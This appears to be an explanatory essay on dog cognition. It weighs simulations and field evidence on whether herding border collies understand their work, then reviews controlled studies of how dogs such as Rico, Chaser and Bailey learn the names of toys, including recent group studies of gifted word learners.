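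A more persuasive result is that the simulated dog weaves from side to side behind the flock, although nobody programmed it to. It weaves because sheep drift off at the edges while it drives, and it has to fetch them. Earlier simulations produced weaving only when programmers built it in. The Kelpie likewise went out to whichever flank sheep were drifting from. Strays are also a large part of a real dog's work. *Sequential Analysis of Livestock Herding Dog and Sheep Interactions*, which coded dog and sheep behaviour in farmyards, found that a single sheep broke away more than three times a minute, more often than any other behaviour occurred.

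Simple rules can move live animals too. *Steering herds away from dangers in dynamic environments* describes the earlier Robot Sheepdog Project, in which a robot herded a flock of ducks. The robot moved to the side of the flock farthest from the goal and then advanced. The layout made this somewhat easier, because the enclosure was circular with the goal at its edge, so the robot could push the ducks along the wall until they reached it.

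### Small and indecisive flocks

A large flock bunches together, but four or five sheep are harder to predict. In sheepdog trials, where dogs and their handlers compete, small groups keep switching between fleeing from the dog and following one another. In *Controlling noisy herds*, Chakrabortty and Bhamla (2024) recorded which way each sheep faced relative to the dog in 21 videos of trials.

In one model of herding, a sheep responds to one influence at a time. It may turn at random, copy another sheep or react to the dog. When reacting to the dog, a sheep that faces it panics and turns in a random direction, one standing side-on turns away, and one already facing away stays as it is. The model has two main quantities, named after handlers' terms. Pressure is the dog's influence on a sheep facing it, divided by the influence of another sheep. Lightness is how strongly a sheep reacts to the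 dog when side-on, as a fraction of its reaction when face to face. A sheep with a lightness of 0.1 is "heavy" and barely reacts to a dog at its side.

More pressure makes the sheep face away from the dog sooner, but how long they stay that way depends only on how often they turn at random. Light sheep, which react readily to a dog, are easier to herd than heavy ones, which react less. Fairly heavy sheep are the easiest to shed (separate from the group) because they tend to turn together from one side to the other and briefly leave an opening, while light sheep panic individually.

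When Chakrabortty and Bhamla let the simulated sheep turn and move at the same time, the flock scattered, so the dog had to separate the two steps. Scientific American's *What AI-herding scientists can learn from watching ‘sheepdog YouTube’* describes the resulting strategy, in which the dog waits until all the sheep happen to face the right way, chases them at once, and pauses when they lose formation. This may reflect patience and good judgement, but a very simple program could also follow the rule "wait until they all face away, then advance".

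Good dogs also adjust their pressure to different sheep. A dog that remembered a particular group was hard to move, and approached it more firmly the next time, would have learned something about how those sheep react. But a dog could also adjust without remembering anything, by pressing harder until the sheep moved.

Tracking data also suggest that real sheep are not interchangeable, unlike those in the 2014 simulation. In *Collective responses of flocking sheep to a herding dog*, Jadhav, Pasqua and colleagues (2024) tracked 14 sheep and a dog, and found a hierarchy among the sheep by measuring the delays between their movements. A dog that understood its flock might learn which sheep to influence first, whereas a dog following the two rules would always pick the furthest one.

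### What the dog inherits

Much of a border collie's herding technique comes from hunting. *The Role of Olfaction in Dogs* describes the hunting sequence that dogs inherited from wolves: looking around, staring at the prey, stalking, chasing, biting, killing and eating. Selective breeding strengthened some of these steps and weakened others. Border collies stare and stalk intensely, and they chase, but they rarely bite and should never kill. Young collies often crouch in front of sheep or circle them before any training.

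In 2025, Hankyeol Jeong, Jaemin Kim and colleagues looked for genetic traces of this breeding by comparing 12 herding breeds with other dogs. They identified adaptations in eight border collie genes linked to memory, motor learning and social interaction, according to the Science Media Centre's *Herding dogs’ genetic pawprint*. This does not establish that breeders have selected collies for intelligence. Cosmos' *That dog herds ducks, kids, just about anything* explains that the team identified what the genes do from studies of people, assuming they have similar effects in dogs. The sample included only 15 border collies, and the NZ Herald quotes a comment that the next step is to confirm one gene's role in bigger populations.

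Even firm genetic results would not settle whether a border collie understands herding. A dog could inherit an urge to circle sheep without knowing what circling achieves, like Dennett's nest-building bird, or it could inherit a talent for learning how sheep behave, which would help it understand them. The review *The Influence of Environmental and Genetic Factors and Training Background* attributes the watching, stalking and harmless chasing to selection, but adds that dogs need proper training to make full use of them. Experimenters could distinguish the urge from the knowledge by comparing untrained dogs with experienced ones in situations where circling makes things worse.

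### What the handler supplies

A handler directs the dog with whistles or spoken commands, and the dog makes the fine adjustments itself. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) lists the common commands in English-speaking countries. "Come-bye" sends the dog clockwise around the sheep and "away" sends it anticlockwise. "Walk up" tells it to approach them directly, and "look back" tells it to leave the sheep it has and fetch others left behind.

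The command "look back" solves a problem that one version of the two-rule dog often could not. For flocks that tended to split, Strömbom and colleagues programmed a dog that responded only to the 20 nearest sheep. It brought in the whole flock of 201 in 56 runs out of 100, and in many of the others it got stuck between groups. They suggested that an instruction might free a real dog or robot in that position. If a handler whistled at that moment, a spectator could easily think the dog had realised that some sheep were missing.

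Keil (2015), in *Human-Sheepdog Distributed Cognitive Systems*, argues that a dog could not complete a trial alone and that the handler makes up for its cognitive limits. On this view, the two form a single system. Baynes-Rock, discussing Keil's work, says that the human knows the goal while the dog manages the sheep from moment to moment. A trial score therefore measures the understanding of dog and handler together, much as the horse Hans could answer sums with the help of a questioner who knew the answer. Unlike Hans's questioner, the handler signals openly and on purpose.

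That division of labour may give some dogs too little credit. The Kelpie brought her flock to the field gate with little guidance, without anyone whistling each turn. But she was a trained farm dog, and may simply have learned that "bring them home" means taking sheep to that gate. The simulation doesn't test this, because its programmers supply the destination.

### What follows from a model that fits

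The two-rule simulation shows that a dog does not need to understand herding to move a flock across an open field, but this does not mean that real dogs lack understanding. A dog that understood herding would also fetch strays and push from behind, because these are good ways to move sheep.

*Shepherding control and herdability in complex multiagent systems* (2023) cites research in which a model based on simple local rules described how people worked together to herd in virtual reality. The model's good fit is no reason to think those people did not know what they were trying to do. A good fit should not count against understanding in dogs either, if we are to be even-handed as Buckner asks.

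Success at herding does not prove understanding either. A dog that brings home every sheep has shown skill, and perhaps considerable flexibility, but the simulated dog also copes with different distances and numbers of sheep by following rules. More successful gathers on ordinary ground will therefore not show whether a dog understands herding. Researchers need signature tests that separate rule-following from understanding.

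### Three tests that could tell them apart

The following three experiments test a border collie's understanding of the goal, the sheep's reactions and the handler's plan. In each, the handler should stay out of sight and silent except for planned commands. The dog's first attempt matters most, because a dog can learn a new rule from a few successes.

To test whether a dog understands the goal, an experimenter could block its usual route. The dog first learns to take sheep to a pen at the bottom of a field. The experimenter then puts up a wire fence between the flock and the pen, with an opening 40 metres to one side, and walks the dog through the opening without the sheep so it knows the way. The two-rule dog would stand opposite the pen and press the sheep against the wire. A dog that understood where the sheep had to go would first drive them sideways along the fence, even though this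 brought them no nearer to the pen.

More elaborate programs might pass this test. *Planning-Assisted Context-Sensitive Autonomous Shepherding of Dispersed Robotic Swarms in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments* (2023) adds planning to Strömbom-style shepherding. A dog that passed would therefore be doing more than following the two simple rules, but it might still be following a mechanical procedure. If it could plan a route for the sheep, it would have an internal model of part of the task, which counts as some understanding on a model-based account. Sheepdog trials include obstacles, but a handler directs the dog around them. Nobody seems to have published a version in which the dog must find the sheep's route by itself.

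Another test would use sheep that do not flee. Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026), in *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, simulated flocks of 46 in which some sheep followed the dog. A dog using the original rules brought in the whole flock only when every sheep fled, because it could not get behind the sheep that followed it. A modified dog checked whether the nearest sheep was approaching. If it was, the dog walked to the destination and let the sheep follow. Otherwise, it herded as usual. The modified dog brought in every sheep, whatever the mix of sheep that followed and sheep that fled.

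One extra rule is therefore enough to deal with tame sheep, if the dog can see how they move. A stricter test would make the dog choose before the sheep move. The dog could first watch from behind a fence while black-faced sheep followed another dog and white-faced sheep ran away from it. The experimenter would then release the watching dog with unfamiliar black-faced sheep that were standing still. A dog following the modified rules would start by herding them, whereas a dog that had learned how black-faced sheep react might set off for the pen and expect them to follow. It could have learned by association that black-faced sheep follow, but it would still have to use that link to move sheep in a way it had never tried. The published test of mixed flocks is a simulation, though the paper mentions anecdotal evidence that a sheepdog can lead a flock.

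To test whether the dog understands the handler's plan, the experimenter could give a command that would defeat the goal. In *Interspecies perception*, Van Arsdale relays an informal case close to this, described by the anthropologists Greg Downey and Paul Keil. A handler called Damian deliberately ordered his dog Whiskey to go clockwise around three sheep, which was likely to make them bolt. Whiskey resisted, and in Damian's account the dog's objections included "I think it's a bad call." Damian insisted, and the sheep got away.

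Whiskey may have foreseen the escape and known that Damian did not want it. But the command may instead have conflicted with an inherited or trained habit of circling to the other side, and a dog can feel such a conflict without any idea of the plan. Or Damian, who knew the command was bad, may have cued Whiskey by giving it less firmly than usual.

In a controlled version, someone who could not see the sheep would play recorded whistles. The dog would hear the same command with the sheep in the same positions, but a gate behind them would be open to the road on some trials and shut on others. The dog would need to see the gate beforehand. A dog that resisted only out of a habit of circling the other way should be equally reluctant in both cases, while one that understood what the handler wanted should resist mainly when the gate was open. The anecdote about Whiskey comes closest to such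 a test, but it had none of these controls. Since a well-trained dog may obey even a foolish command, experimenters should record how long it hesitates as well as whether it refuses.

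## What Rico and Chaser knew about the names of their toys

Handlers use whistles to tell a herding collie what to do. A word like "ball" seems to specify the object of an action, though a dog that brings the ball may not understand the word that way. Researchers call a spoken word that an animal has learned to connect with an object a "label", and a dog could know the label "ball" at three depths.

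| Depth | What the dog has learned | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | The sound sets off one act, which is fetching the ball | Bring the ball when asked |
| Object | The sound goes with one particular object, whatever the dog has to do with it | Also touch the ball, or carry another toy to it |
| Kind | The word stands for a kind of thing and can be used in new ways | Also recognise a ball it has never seen, or work out from a speaker's behaviour what a new word refers to |

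An adult who passes the salt when asked has shown only that she knows the routine. We assume she knows more because at other times she has complained that there is no salt left, or found it in an unfamiliar jar. Dogs can't tell us that a ball is missing, so experimenters have to arrange situations in which the three depths of understanding lead to different behaviour.

### Fetching by label

Rico, a pet border collie born in 1994, knew labels for more than 200 toys and balls, according to his owners. They began teaching him when he was ten months old by putting three things in different parts of the flat and asking for one of them. After that, they introduced each new toy by saying its label two or three times and letting him play with it.

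Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested the owners' claim in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (2004). They divided 200 of the toys at random into 20 sets of ten. For each set, the owner waited with Rico in another room and asked him for two toys, one after the other. Rico couldn't see the owner or the experimenter while he was choosing, so neither could cue him. He brought the right toy 37 times out of 40, compared with about four expected by chance.

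Other dogs have since done about as well. Pilley and Reid (2010, *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*) trained Chaser, a border collie, for three years. Griebel and Oller (2012, *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*) tested Bailey, a twelve-year-old lap dog whose owner had taught her through play. Van der Zee, Zulch and Mills (2012, *Word Generalization by a Dog (Canis familiaris)*) experimented with Gable, another border collie, and Grassmann, Kaminski and Tomasello (2012, *How two word-trained dogs integrate pointing and naming*) worked with two more, Paddy and Betsy.

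| Dog | Labels the dog was supposed to know | Toys in each set | Correct | Expected by luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rico | 200 | 10 | 37 of 40 | about 4 |
| Chaser | 1,022 | 10 | 46 of 50 | about 5 |
| Bailey | 117 | 10 (7 in one set) | 21 of 24 | about 3 |
| Gable | 54 | 10 | 43 of 54 | about 6 |
| Paddy | about 60 | 6 | 42 of 47 | about 9 |
| Betsy | 300 | 6 | 43 of 46 | about 9 |

Cueing is unlikely to explain these scores. Most of the dogs chose out of sight of the person who had asked. The tests of Paddy and Betsy guarded against cueing less well, because the experimenter knew the answer and was in view, although she looked at the dog and not at the toys. Bailey also brought 13 of 16 toys correctly for two strangers, a woman with a German accent and a man from California, who sounded nothing like her owner from Tennessee. She must have been recognising the words and not just one person's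 way of saying them.

Chaser's score in the table comes from a public demonstration in a college auditorium, months after her training had ended. Students chose the toys, wrote the lists and laid the toys out behind the trainer's back, while about 100 people watched noisily. Pilley and Reid had also tested her every month at home. They drew 100 of the toys she had learned, split them into five groups of 20 and spread each group on a bedroom floor. Chaser received each request in the living room, where the trainer could not see the toys or watch her choose. In 145 of these tests, she always got at least 18 out of 20 right. A dog choosing at random would average one. Nobody put the toys back after she fetched them, so her later choices were easier and only one toy was left for the last request, but this explains very little of her score.

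Getting her to this point took four or five hours of training a day. The trainers wrote each toy's label on it so that they would all use the same word. To teach a label, they held up the toy and pointed at it, hid it and asked Chaser to find it, and they repeated the word 20 to 40 times in a session. They counted a label as learned when she had picked the right toy out of eight, eight times in a row. The probability of doing that by luck is

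(1/8)⁸ ≈ 0.00000006

or about 1 in 17 million. This is the probability for a single attempt, and whenever Chaser failed, the trainers taught her some more and let her try again, without counting the failures. With odds this long, the extra attempts hardly matter. A trainer who unintentionally looked at the right toy would matter a great deal, so the monthly tests in separate rooms are better evidence than the 1 in 17 million.

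A dog that had learned each name only as part of a fetching routine could get all of these scores. In a commentary on the Rico experiments, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether Rico took the sound "sock" as a word for a sock or as a command to fetch the sock. HealthDay's *Dog Sheds Light on Language Development* reports his view that Rico may have learned only a routine involving the word. Learning a thousand such routines would take more memory than learning ten, but it would not show deeper understanding. Kaminski and her colleagues anticipated Bloom's objection and replied that Rico could also follow instructions to put a toy in a box or take it to a particular person, but they had only anecdotes to support this.

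### Choosing the toy without a label

How a dog learns a new label might reveal more than how many labels it knows. Kaminski and her colleagues put one new toy among seven familiar ones. The owner first asked for a familiar toy and then, on the second or third request, used a word Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new toy in 7 of 10 sessions, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

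In choice by exclusion, a dog that hears an unfamiliar label picks the unfamiliar item because the other items already have labels. Children do this too. Pilley and Reid describe an experiment by Carey and Bartlett in which an adult asked three- and four-year-olds for the "chromium" tray, not the red one. The children had never heard the word used for a shade of green, but they fetched the green tray. Carey and Bartlett called this rapid learning fast mapping, which means forming a lasting link between a new word and its object after one or very few exposures.

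Fast mapping requires the child or dog to remember the word later. Four weeks after the exclusion test, the researchers tested Rico on toys he had chosen correctly, placing each among four familiar toys and four brand-new ones. He brought the right toy in 3 of 6 sessions. With different toys and a delay of only ten minutes, he did so in 4 of 6.

When Rico made a mistake in the four-week test, he always chose an unfamiliar toy, so his score should be compared with that of a dog that ignores the familiar toys and guesses among the other five. Such a dog would get at least 3 of 6 right about one time in ten, and at least 4 of 6 about one time in sixty. The four-week result is therefore weak evidence of memory, though Kaminski and her colleagues compared it to the performance of three-year-olds. They concluded that Rico could fast map and that the ability depends on general learning and memory,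 not on a language-learning mechanism that only humans have.

Pilley and Reid summarise two objections by Markman and Abelev, one of which is that Rico may have preferred new toys. He did leave the new toy alone when his owner asked for a familiar one, but this doesn't rule out the preference, because a familiar label could override it. The preference would then decide his choice only when he didn't know the word. The study lacked a control request without a label, such as "fetch", to show how often he would bring the new toy anyway. Even the original paper acknowledges that Rico may have rejected the familiar toys because they were not new rather than because they had labels.

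When Grassmann and colleagues used a new word to ask the dogs Paddy and Betsy for a new toy, Paddy brought it in 10 of 12 trials and Betsy in only 2 of 11. The researchers argue that Betsy's failure contradicts the claim that dogs pass such tests because they like new things. Her failure does suggest that a new word and a new toy are not always enough for a dog to pass, but it cannot explain why Paddy succeeded. Each dog also brought the new toy nine times before anyone had asked for it, and each time the researchers started again with another set.

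Bailey had the opposite problem. In her first exclusion test, she brought the new toy in only 2 of 10 trials, barking and sometimes refusing to go. She took more than two minutes on average to bring a wrong toy, compared with 15 seconds when asked for a toy she knew. Twice she handled the new toy, and even carried it a few steps, before dropping it and bringing an old one. She evidently knew which toy was new and did not want to bring it, so exclusion tests partly measure how a dog feels about strange objects.

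Even if a dog really did choose a toy by exclusion, that would not show that it had learned more than fetching routines. A dog with a routine for each of seven toys might fetch the eighth when it hears an unfamiliar word, just because none of its routines fits that word.

### Bailey's two new toys

Markman and Abelev's other objection was that reward could explain Rico's performance on the later memory test. Griebel and Oller developed a similar argument. In that test, the toy the owner asked for was the only one Rico had fetched just once before. The others were either familiar toys or four brand new ones. He could have picked the right toy by remembering that he had recently seen it or been rewarded for fetching it, even if he had forgotten its name. Griebel and Oller call this "extended exclusion".

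The two explanations predict different results when a dog must choose between two toys it has met equally often. A dog that has learned the labels will know which toy to bring, while one relying on extended exclusion will have to guess. Griebel and Oller tried this with Bailey and two new toys, Triceratops and Dora the Explorer. In each of four sessions, her owner played with her and each toy while repeating its label, and Bailey then took exclusion and memory tests like Rico's. By then she had become more willing to bring new toys. She got 8 of 11 right in the exclusion tests and 6 of 10 in the memory tests, both better than chance.

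Each session ended with only Triceratops and Dora on the floor. When Bailey's owner asked for one of them, Bailey was right in 16 of 40 trials, slightly fewer than the 20 expected by chance. In the same sessions, she made one mistake in 37 requests for toys she already knew, so she had not lost interest in the game. She had learned that Triceratops and Dora were the recent toys, but not which name belonged to which toy.

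Bailey eventually learned their labels, after more than 150 practice fetches over more than a month. In her last two tests, she chose correctly between the two toys in 15 of 20 trials.

Bailey's failure means that a dog can pass Rico's tests without having learned which word goes with which toy. According to Griebel and Oller, Chaser passed the same kinds of test, so her success does not establish fast mapping either. Rico may still have learned his new labels where Bailey did not. She was an old dog, and her owner had been teaching her words at a leisurely pace for years.

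Young children have the same difficulty. Griebel and Oller cite an experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues in which children aged two to four correctly picked out two new objects by exclusion, one at a time. When the researchers then showed them both objects alongside two familiar ones, fewer than half got all four trials right. Anyone who rejects exclusion followed by a memory test as evidence of fast mapping in dogs should also reject it in children.

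### Separating the toy from the action

Chaser's trainers designed an experiment to answer Bloom's question about the sock. They chose three cloth toys, called Lips, ABC and Lamb, and three commands. "Take" meant picking the toy up in her mouth, "paw" meant touching it with a front paw, and "nose" meant touching it with her nose. Chaser already knew the toys and the commands, but Pilley and Reid report that she had never practised any of the commands with any of these toys.

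The experimenter gave each instruction and stayed behind a cloth barrier, where he could not see what Chaser did. He called "Good dog!" at the end of every trial whether she was right or wrong, so she could not learn the answers from his praise. Three judges watched the video with the sound off and noted what she did and to which toy, then watched it again with the sound on to compare their notes with the instructions. They agreed that she had done the right thing to the right toy in all 14 trials, which included all nine combinations.

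Pilley and Reid calculate the probability of this result for a dog choosing at random among the nine combinations:

(1/9)¹⁴ ≈ 0.00000000000004

or about 1 in 23 trillion. The number is striking, but nobody had suggested that Chaser chose at random. Bloom's rival is a dog for which "lamb" means "fetch the lamb". That dog would have picked up the right toy every time and been correct only in the five trials with "take". Another rival understands the commands but picks toys by luck, and it would get all 14 right with probability (1/3)¹⁴, which is about 1 in 5 million. Neither can explain what Chaser did.

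Grassmann and colleagues objected that Chaser might have learned whole phrases during training, with "take ball" as one command and "nose ball" as another. This would not have helped her with combinations she had never heard, and all nine were new to her when she first heard them. People may not remember every phrase spoken to a dog in three years of daily games, so she may have heard some of the combinations before. But the objection would then require her to have practised all nine, which seems unlikely for three toys that the researchers picked arbitrarily from more than a thousand.

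These results put Chaser at the object depth. Pilley and Reid go further and say that she understood reference, meaning that the word stood for the toy. But she could also have passed if "lamb" sent her to the lamb and "paw" made her put a paw on whatever she had reached. Her labels would then still work with any action, as the object depth requires, but it is less clear that they would be names the way "lamb" is a name for us.

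In 2013 John Pilley published a study of longer instructions naming two toys. Chaser could distinguish "to ball take Frisbee" from "to Frisbee take ball", Scientific American reports. A photograph in Science News' *Dog sniffs out grammar* shows one version of the test, in which she heard the instruction before she could see any of the toys. She then consistently turned round, took the correct toy from the head of a bed and carried it to the other toy in the living room.

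To do this, she had to remember two labels and treat one as the thing to carry and the other as the place to put it. A dog that fetched whatever it heard named could not do that. She did not need to understand grammar as people do, because a rule such as "pick up the toy named last and take it to the other one" would be enough for sentences of this form. But to follow that rule, she would still have to treat "ball" as a label for the ball in both roles, which supports the object depth.

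Van der Zee and colleagues mention a mongrel that, like Chaser, combined words and actions. On commands such as "stick point", it either fetched an object or pointed at it with its nose. The controlled tests of Rico and Bailey involved only fetching, so they show no more than a fetching routine. Rico may have known more, but nobody tested him as Pilley and Reid tested Chaser.

### From one ball to other balls

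Bloom also argued that children understand words as referring to kinds of things. A child who knows "sock" can ask for any sock, point one out, or say there are none. Each of Chaser's 1,022 labels referred to a single toy, so each was more like "Fido" than "dog".

Pilley and Reid therefore taught her three category words, "toy", "ball" and "Frisbee". She had 116 balls and 26 Frisbees, and they expected her to recognise these by shape. "Toy" was harder because the house also contained similar-looking things that belonged to the family. The toys were the ones she was allowed to play with. Pilley and Reid report that she learned all three words. Each ball then had three labels: its own name, "ball" and "toy".

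A dog that accepted only one label per object could not have done this, so it is some evidence of the kind depth. The evidence would be stronger if the objects had been new to Chaser. She already knew an individual label for every toy in the experiment and could remember a great many toys, so she might have learned which ones people called "ball" much as she learned which one they called "Lamb". A test of whether she had the idea of a ball would have to use balls she had never seen, alongside new objects that were not balls.

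Van der Zee and colleagues ran a test of this sort with Gable. They adapted an experiment by Landau, Smith and Jones, who showed children and adults an unfamiliar object, called it a "dax", and asked which of two other objects was also a dax. People usually choose the one with the same shape, even if its size or texture differs. Psychologists call this the shape bias, and it helps explain how a child who has learned "cup" from one cup can apply the word to others.

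Gable's dax was a furry, light blue foam shape, 7.6 centimetres wide. The researchers also made versions that differed in size, texture or shape. They used the same materials and let Gable mouth all the objects so that he could not rely on scent. After ten minutes of games with the dax, Gable had to choose between two objects at a time when his owner asked for the dax.

| What matched the dax | After 10 minutes of practice | After 39 days of practice |
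|---|---|---|
| Size | 10 of 10 | 3 of 12 |
| Texture | 2 of 8 | 8 of 10 |
| Shape | 1 of 8 | 5 of 10 |

The first column suggests that Gable extended the word by size. But the other sizes were both larger than the dax, so he may only have preferred objects that were easy to carry. The researchers tested this possibility with a second word, "gnark", for an object of medium size. Gable did not favour the smaller objects. He chose an object of the gnark's size in 13 of 18 trials and one of its shape in 12 of 19. Although these scores are close, Van der Zee and colleagues count only the preference for size as real, because only that one passed the usual statistical threshold. Gable had also developed a habit of choosing whichever object was on the right. The gnark experiment is therefore good evidence that he did not simply prefer small objects, but it does little to show that size matters more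 to him than shape.

The second column comes from a repeat of the dax experiment four months later, after Gable had taken the dax home. This time he seemed to choose by texture, though 8 of 10 falls just short of the same threshold. Van der Zee and colleagues conclude that his word learning differs qualitatively from that of humans, whose shape bias stays the same with practice. They suggest that people identify objects mostly by sight, while Gable may have relied on what he could feel with his mouth.

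Gable's kinds need not match ours for him to reach the kind depth. An animal that carries its toys in its mouth might sensibly group them by how they feel there. But the basis of his choices changed between the two tests, which is a reason to doubt that he reached it. He also had to choose one of two objects, and most of the pairs did not include the dax. His choices show which object seemed closer to a dax, but he may not have thought that either was one. Only his fetching of familiar toys is well established, which puts him at the routine depth with Rico and Bailey.

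### Working out what the speaker means

A child can learn a word for something out of sight by noticing what the speaker is attending to. In an experiment that Pilley and Reid describe, the psychologist Dare Baldwin used this to separate understanding from association. An adult looked into one of two closed containers and said, "It's a modi." She then gave the infant the toy from the other container, and ten seconds later the toy from the container she had looked into. Infants chose the toy that the adult had been looking at when she spoke. If they had simply linked the word with whatever appeared next, they would have chosen the other toy.

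Pilley and Reid say that Chaser met Baldwin's standard for understanding reference. But none of their four experiments separated the effect of the speaker's attention from that of simple pairing in this way, and Chaser's trainers had always taught her with the toy in plain view.

Tempelmann, Kaminski and Tomasello (2014), in *Do Domestic Dogs Learn Words Based on Humans’ Referential Behaviour?*, tested four border collies that each knew at least 35 labels. In one experiment, the researchers hid three new toys in three buckets. The dog's owner looked into one bucket, pointed at the toy and named it several times, then tipped out all three toys at once. When the owner later asked for the toy from another room, a dog choosing at random would have been right at the first attempt in about 8 of 24 trials. Paddy got 12, Joey 11, Betsy 9 and Arco 6. None of these scores is clearly better than luck,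 though Paddy beat chance when the researchers also counted his second attempts.

Even Paddy may have remembered only which toy his owner had made a fuss of. To check, the researchers had her name one hidden toy in each of two pairs, then ask for one of the named toys when all four toys were on the floor. He was right in 7 of 24 trials. Random choice among four toys would give about 6, so he showed no sign of having learned the labels. Tempelmann and colleagues use a chance level of one half, reasoning that only two toys had labels, but Paddy brought an unlabelled toy in more than half of the trials.

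Another experiment was more like Baldwin's. The owner named one of two toys, one in the open and the other hidden from the dog behind a barrier. Guessing would average 14 correct out of 28, and the four dogs scored between 11 and 18. Paddy scored 18. He got 6 of his first 12 right and 10 of his last 12, so he may have been learning the task. But this compares parts of one dog's results, and nobody has repeated the test with him.

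The dogs' failure is weak evidence about whether they can follow a speaker's meaning, because most of them also did badly when the owner named the toy in plain view. Simple association should have been enough for that, yet Joey got only 4 of 14 right and Arco 9. Only Betsy did fairly well, with 11. Tempelmann and colleagues conclude that their tasks were probably too demanding in general. The dogs were used to learning a label while playing with the toy, but here they had to sit still on a lead and watch.

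When an adult points at a new object but asks for "the car", two-year-olds hand over the new object, as though they assume it must be a car. Grassmann and colleagues tested the dogs Paddy and Betsy with the same kind of conflict. In 7 of 10 trials, Paddy ignored the finger and brought the toy that was named, and Betsy did so in 8 of 12. When the experimenter pointed at a familiar toy but used a new word, in a little over half the trials the dogs brought the new toy next to it.

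The dogs still paid some attention to the pointing. In trials with a new word, Paddy touched the toy she was pointing at first in 8 of 12 cases, and Betsy in 9 of 11. They did this less often when the label was familiar, in 5 of 10 cases for Paddy and 4 of 12 for Betsy. Grassmann and colleagues suggest that the dogs took the gesture as a rough indication of where to go and the label as an instruction about what to bring.

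This fits the view that each label was tied to one toy and that the speaker could not use it for another. But bringing the real car when someone asks for "the car" is reasonable, even if she is pointing at something else. The owners had also spent years rewarding the dogs for obeying labels and had never pointed when teaching them. Chaser's trainers had pointed, and Grassmann and colleagues think she might have followed the pointing instead of the label.

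Some of these dogs may understand requests in ways they have not been taught. Grassmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a person showed label-trained dogs a replica of the toy she wanted, and the dogs used it to work out what to bring. Most did not have to learn how, according to Tempelmann and colleagues. Grassmann and colleagues use this to answer Markman and Abelev's further suspicion that the dogs give only conditioned responses to particular sounds. This is a fair answer, although a replica, unlike a word, looks like the toy it stands for.

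### One dog, one game

Most of these conclusions depend on one or two dogs, which matters more for failures than for successes. If Chaser can combine a label with a new action, then at least one dog can, but Gable's failure to go by shape doesn't show that other dogs would fail. Researchers also have no good way to know how typical such dogs are, because they find them when an owner notices an exceptional pet. Pilley insisted, in an interview quoted by Scientific American, that "Chaser is not special". Kaminski, however, told Griebel and Oller that some border collies never learn many labels even with training. To find out who is right, researchers would need to teach a larger group of dogs in the same way, and they have since begun to do so.

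Pilley and Reid wanted to find out what a dog could achieve with intensive teaching, and they say they were not measuring what Chaser could do without it. After thousands of hours of word games, she had met so many kinds of request that it is hard to be sure which later ones were new to her. Rico and Bailey had far less formal teaching, but nobody recorded everything their owners said to them.

Almost every test ended with the dog choosing one of several toys on the floor, so a dog that knew much more about the word "ball" would have had little chance to show it. In 6 of the 11 trials in which Gable failed to bring the right familiar toy, he hesitated, whined and seemed to wait for further instructions. He may have forgotten the label, or he may have known which toy he wanted but been unable to find it. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by asking for a well-known toy that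 was not in the set and leaving the door to another room open. A dog that had only a routine would have nothing to fetch, while one that knew what it was looking for might ignore the other toys and search the other room.

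## Dogs that learn toy names easily: group studies since 2021

Researchers at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest have used the same method to teach toy names to a group of dogs, whereas Rico and Chaser were each studied individually. Almost none of the dogs learned. The researchers call the rare dogs that do learn gifted word learners, and they have found dozens of them around the world. Having several such dogs lets them study how the dogs learn names, whether anyone has to teach them, and whether they can apply one word to a whole category of toys.

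### Three months of lessons

For their teaching experiment in *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, Fugazza, Dror and colleagues (2021) recruited 47 dogs that liked to fetch but knew no toy names. Thirteen owners gave up before the first test, which left 19 adult dogs and 15 puppies. The researchers also searched worldwide for two years to find six dogs that already knew at least 15 toy names each. The best of these, Whisky, fetched 54 of 59 toys correctly in a preliminary test.

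All the owners followed the same programme, which the researchers based on how the six experienced dogs seemed to have learned. In several short play sessions a day, the owners showed the dog a toy, repeated the toy's name, tugged on it, threw it and asked for it back. A trainer coached the owners every week. Once a month, the researchers tested each dog on its first two toys, which lay where the owner could not see them. In each of 12 trials, the owner asked for one of the two toys.

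Fugazza and her colleagues found that the puppies did no better than the adults, although they had expected dogs to differ by degrees, with the puppies ahead. In the first month the beginners averaged 54%, when guessing would give 50%. The one exception was an adult border collie called Oliva, who got all 12 choices right. A guessing dog would do that one time in 4,096, so even among 34 dogs it was very unlikely to be luck. Oliva learned ten toy names in her first month and eleven more in her second, but she died soon afterwards. The six experienced dogs passed too, and learned about seven new names a month.

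The researchers conclude that dogs differ in kind, not just in degree, in their ability to learn toy names. They compare this ability to absolute pitch, which lets a few musicians name a note without hearing another note first. Most musicians never acquire absolute pitch, however long they practise.

Six of the seven successful dogs had known toy names before they started, so practice might explain their success. The researchers respond that Oliva succeeded without such practice. But one dog is limited evidence, and Oliva was not a typical recruit. Her owner in Brazil had asked to join because Oliva seemed to listen to speech in an unusual way. Better evidence is that Oliva, Max, Nalani and Squall all had owners with other dogs, past or present, and none of those other dogs had learned toy names.

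The difference may not be one of kind. Bailey, the Yorkshire terrier, learned new labels, but slowly. *A citizen science model turns anecdotes into evidence* (Dror, Miklósi and colleagues, 2023) mentions dogs in other studies that learned the names of a few objects, such as a spoon or a brush, after hundreds of repetitions. If training stops too early, researchers cannot tell a slow learner from a dog that cannot learn.

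### Finding and testing dogs at home

Gifted dogs are too rare to find by testing only dogs that live near a laboratory. The Budapest group therefore used citizen science, in which members of the public help collect data. Between 2018 and 2023, the group appealed through social media and the press for owners who believed their dogs knew the names of toys. Each applicant first had to test the dog at home, with the toys in a different room, and send in a video.

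The researchers then ran their own test over the internet. The owner set up one camera in the room with the toys and another in the room where the owner waited, so that the researchers could watch both at once. They told the owner which toy to ask for, following a random order that they had fixed beforehand. If the dog brought the wrong toy, the owner could ask again, but the second attempt did not count. A dog that supposedly knew 20 names chose from 20 toys, and the owner put the fetched toys back after every five requests. At least 16 toys were always on the floor, so the researchers used a chance level of one in 16 throughout, which overestimates how often a dog would succeed by guessing.

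These precautions guard well against cueing. By March 2023, 41 dogs had passed the test. They brought the right toy 75% of the time on average, and the researchers confirmed between 5 and 86 toy names for each dog.

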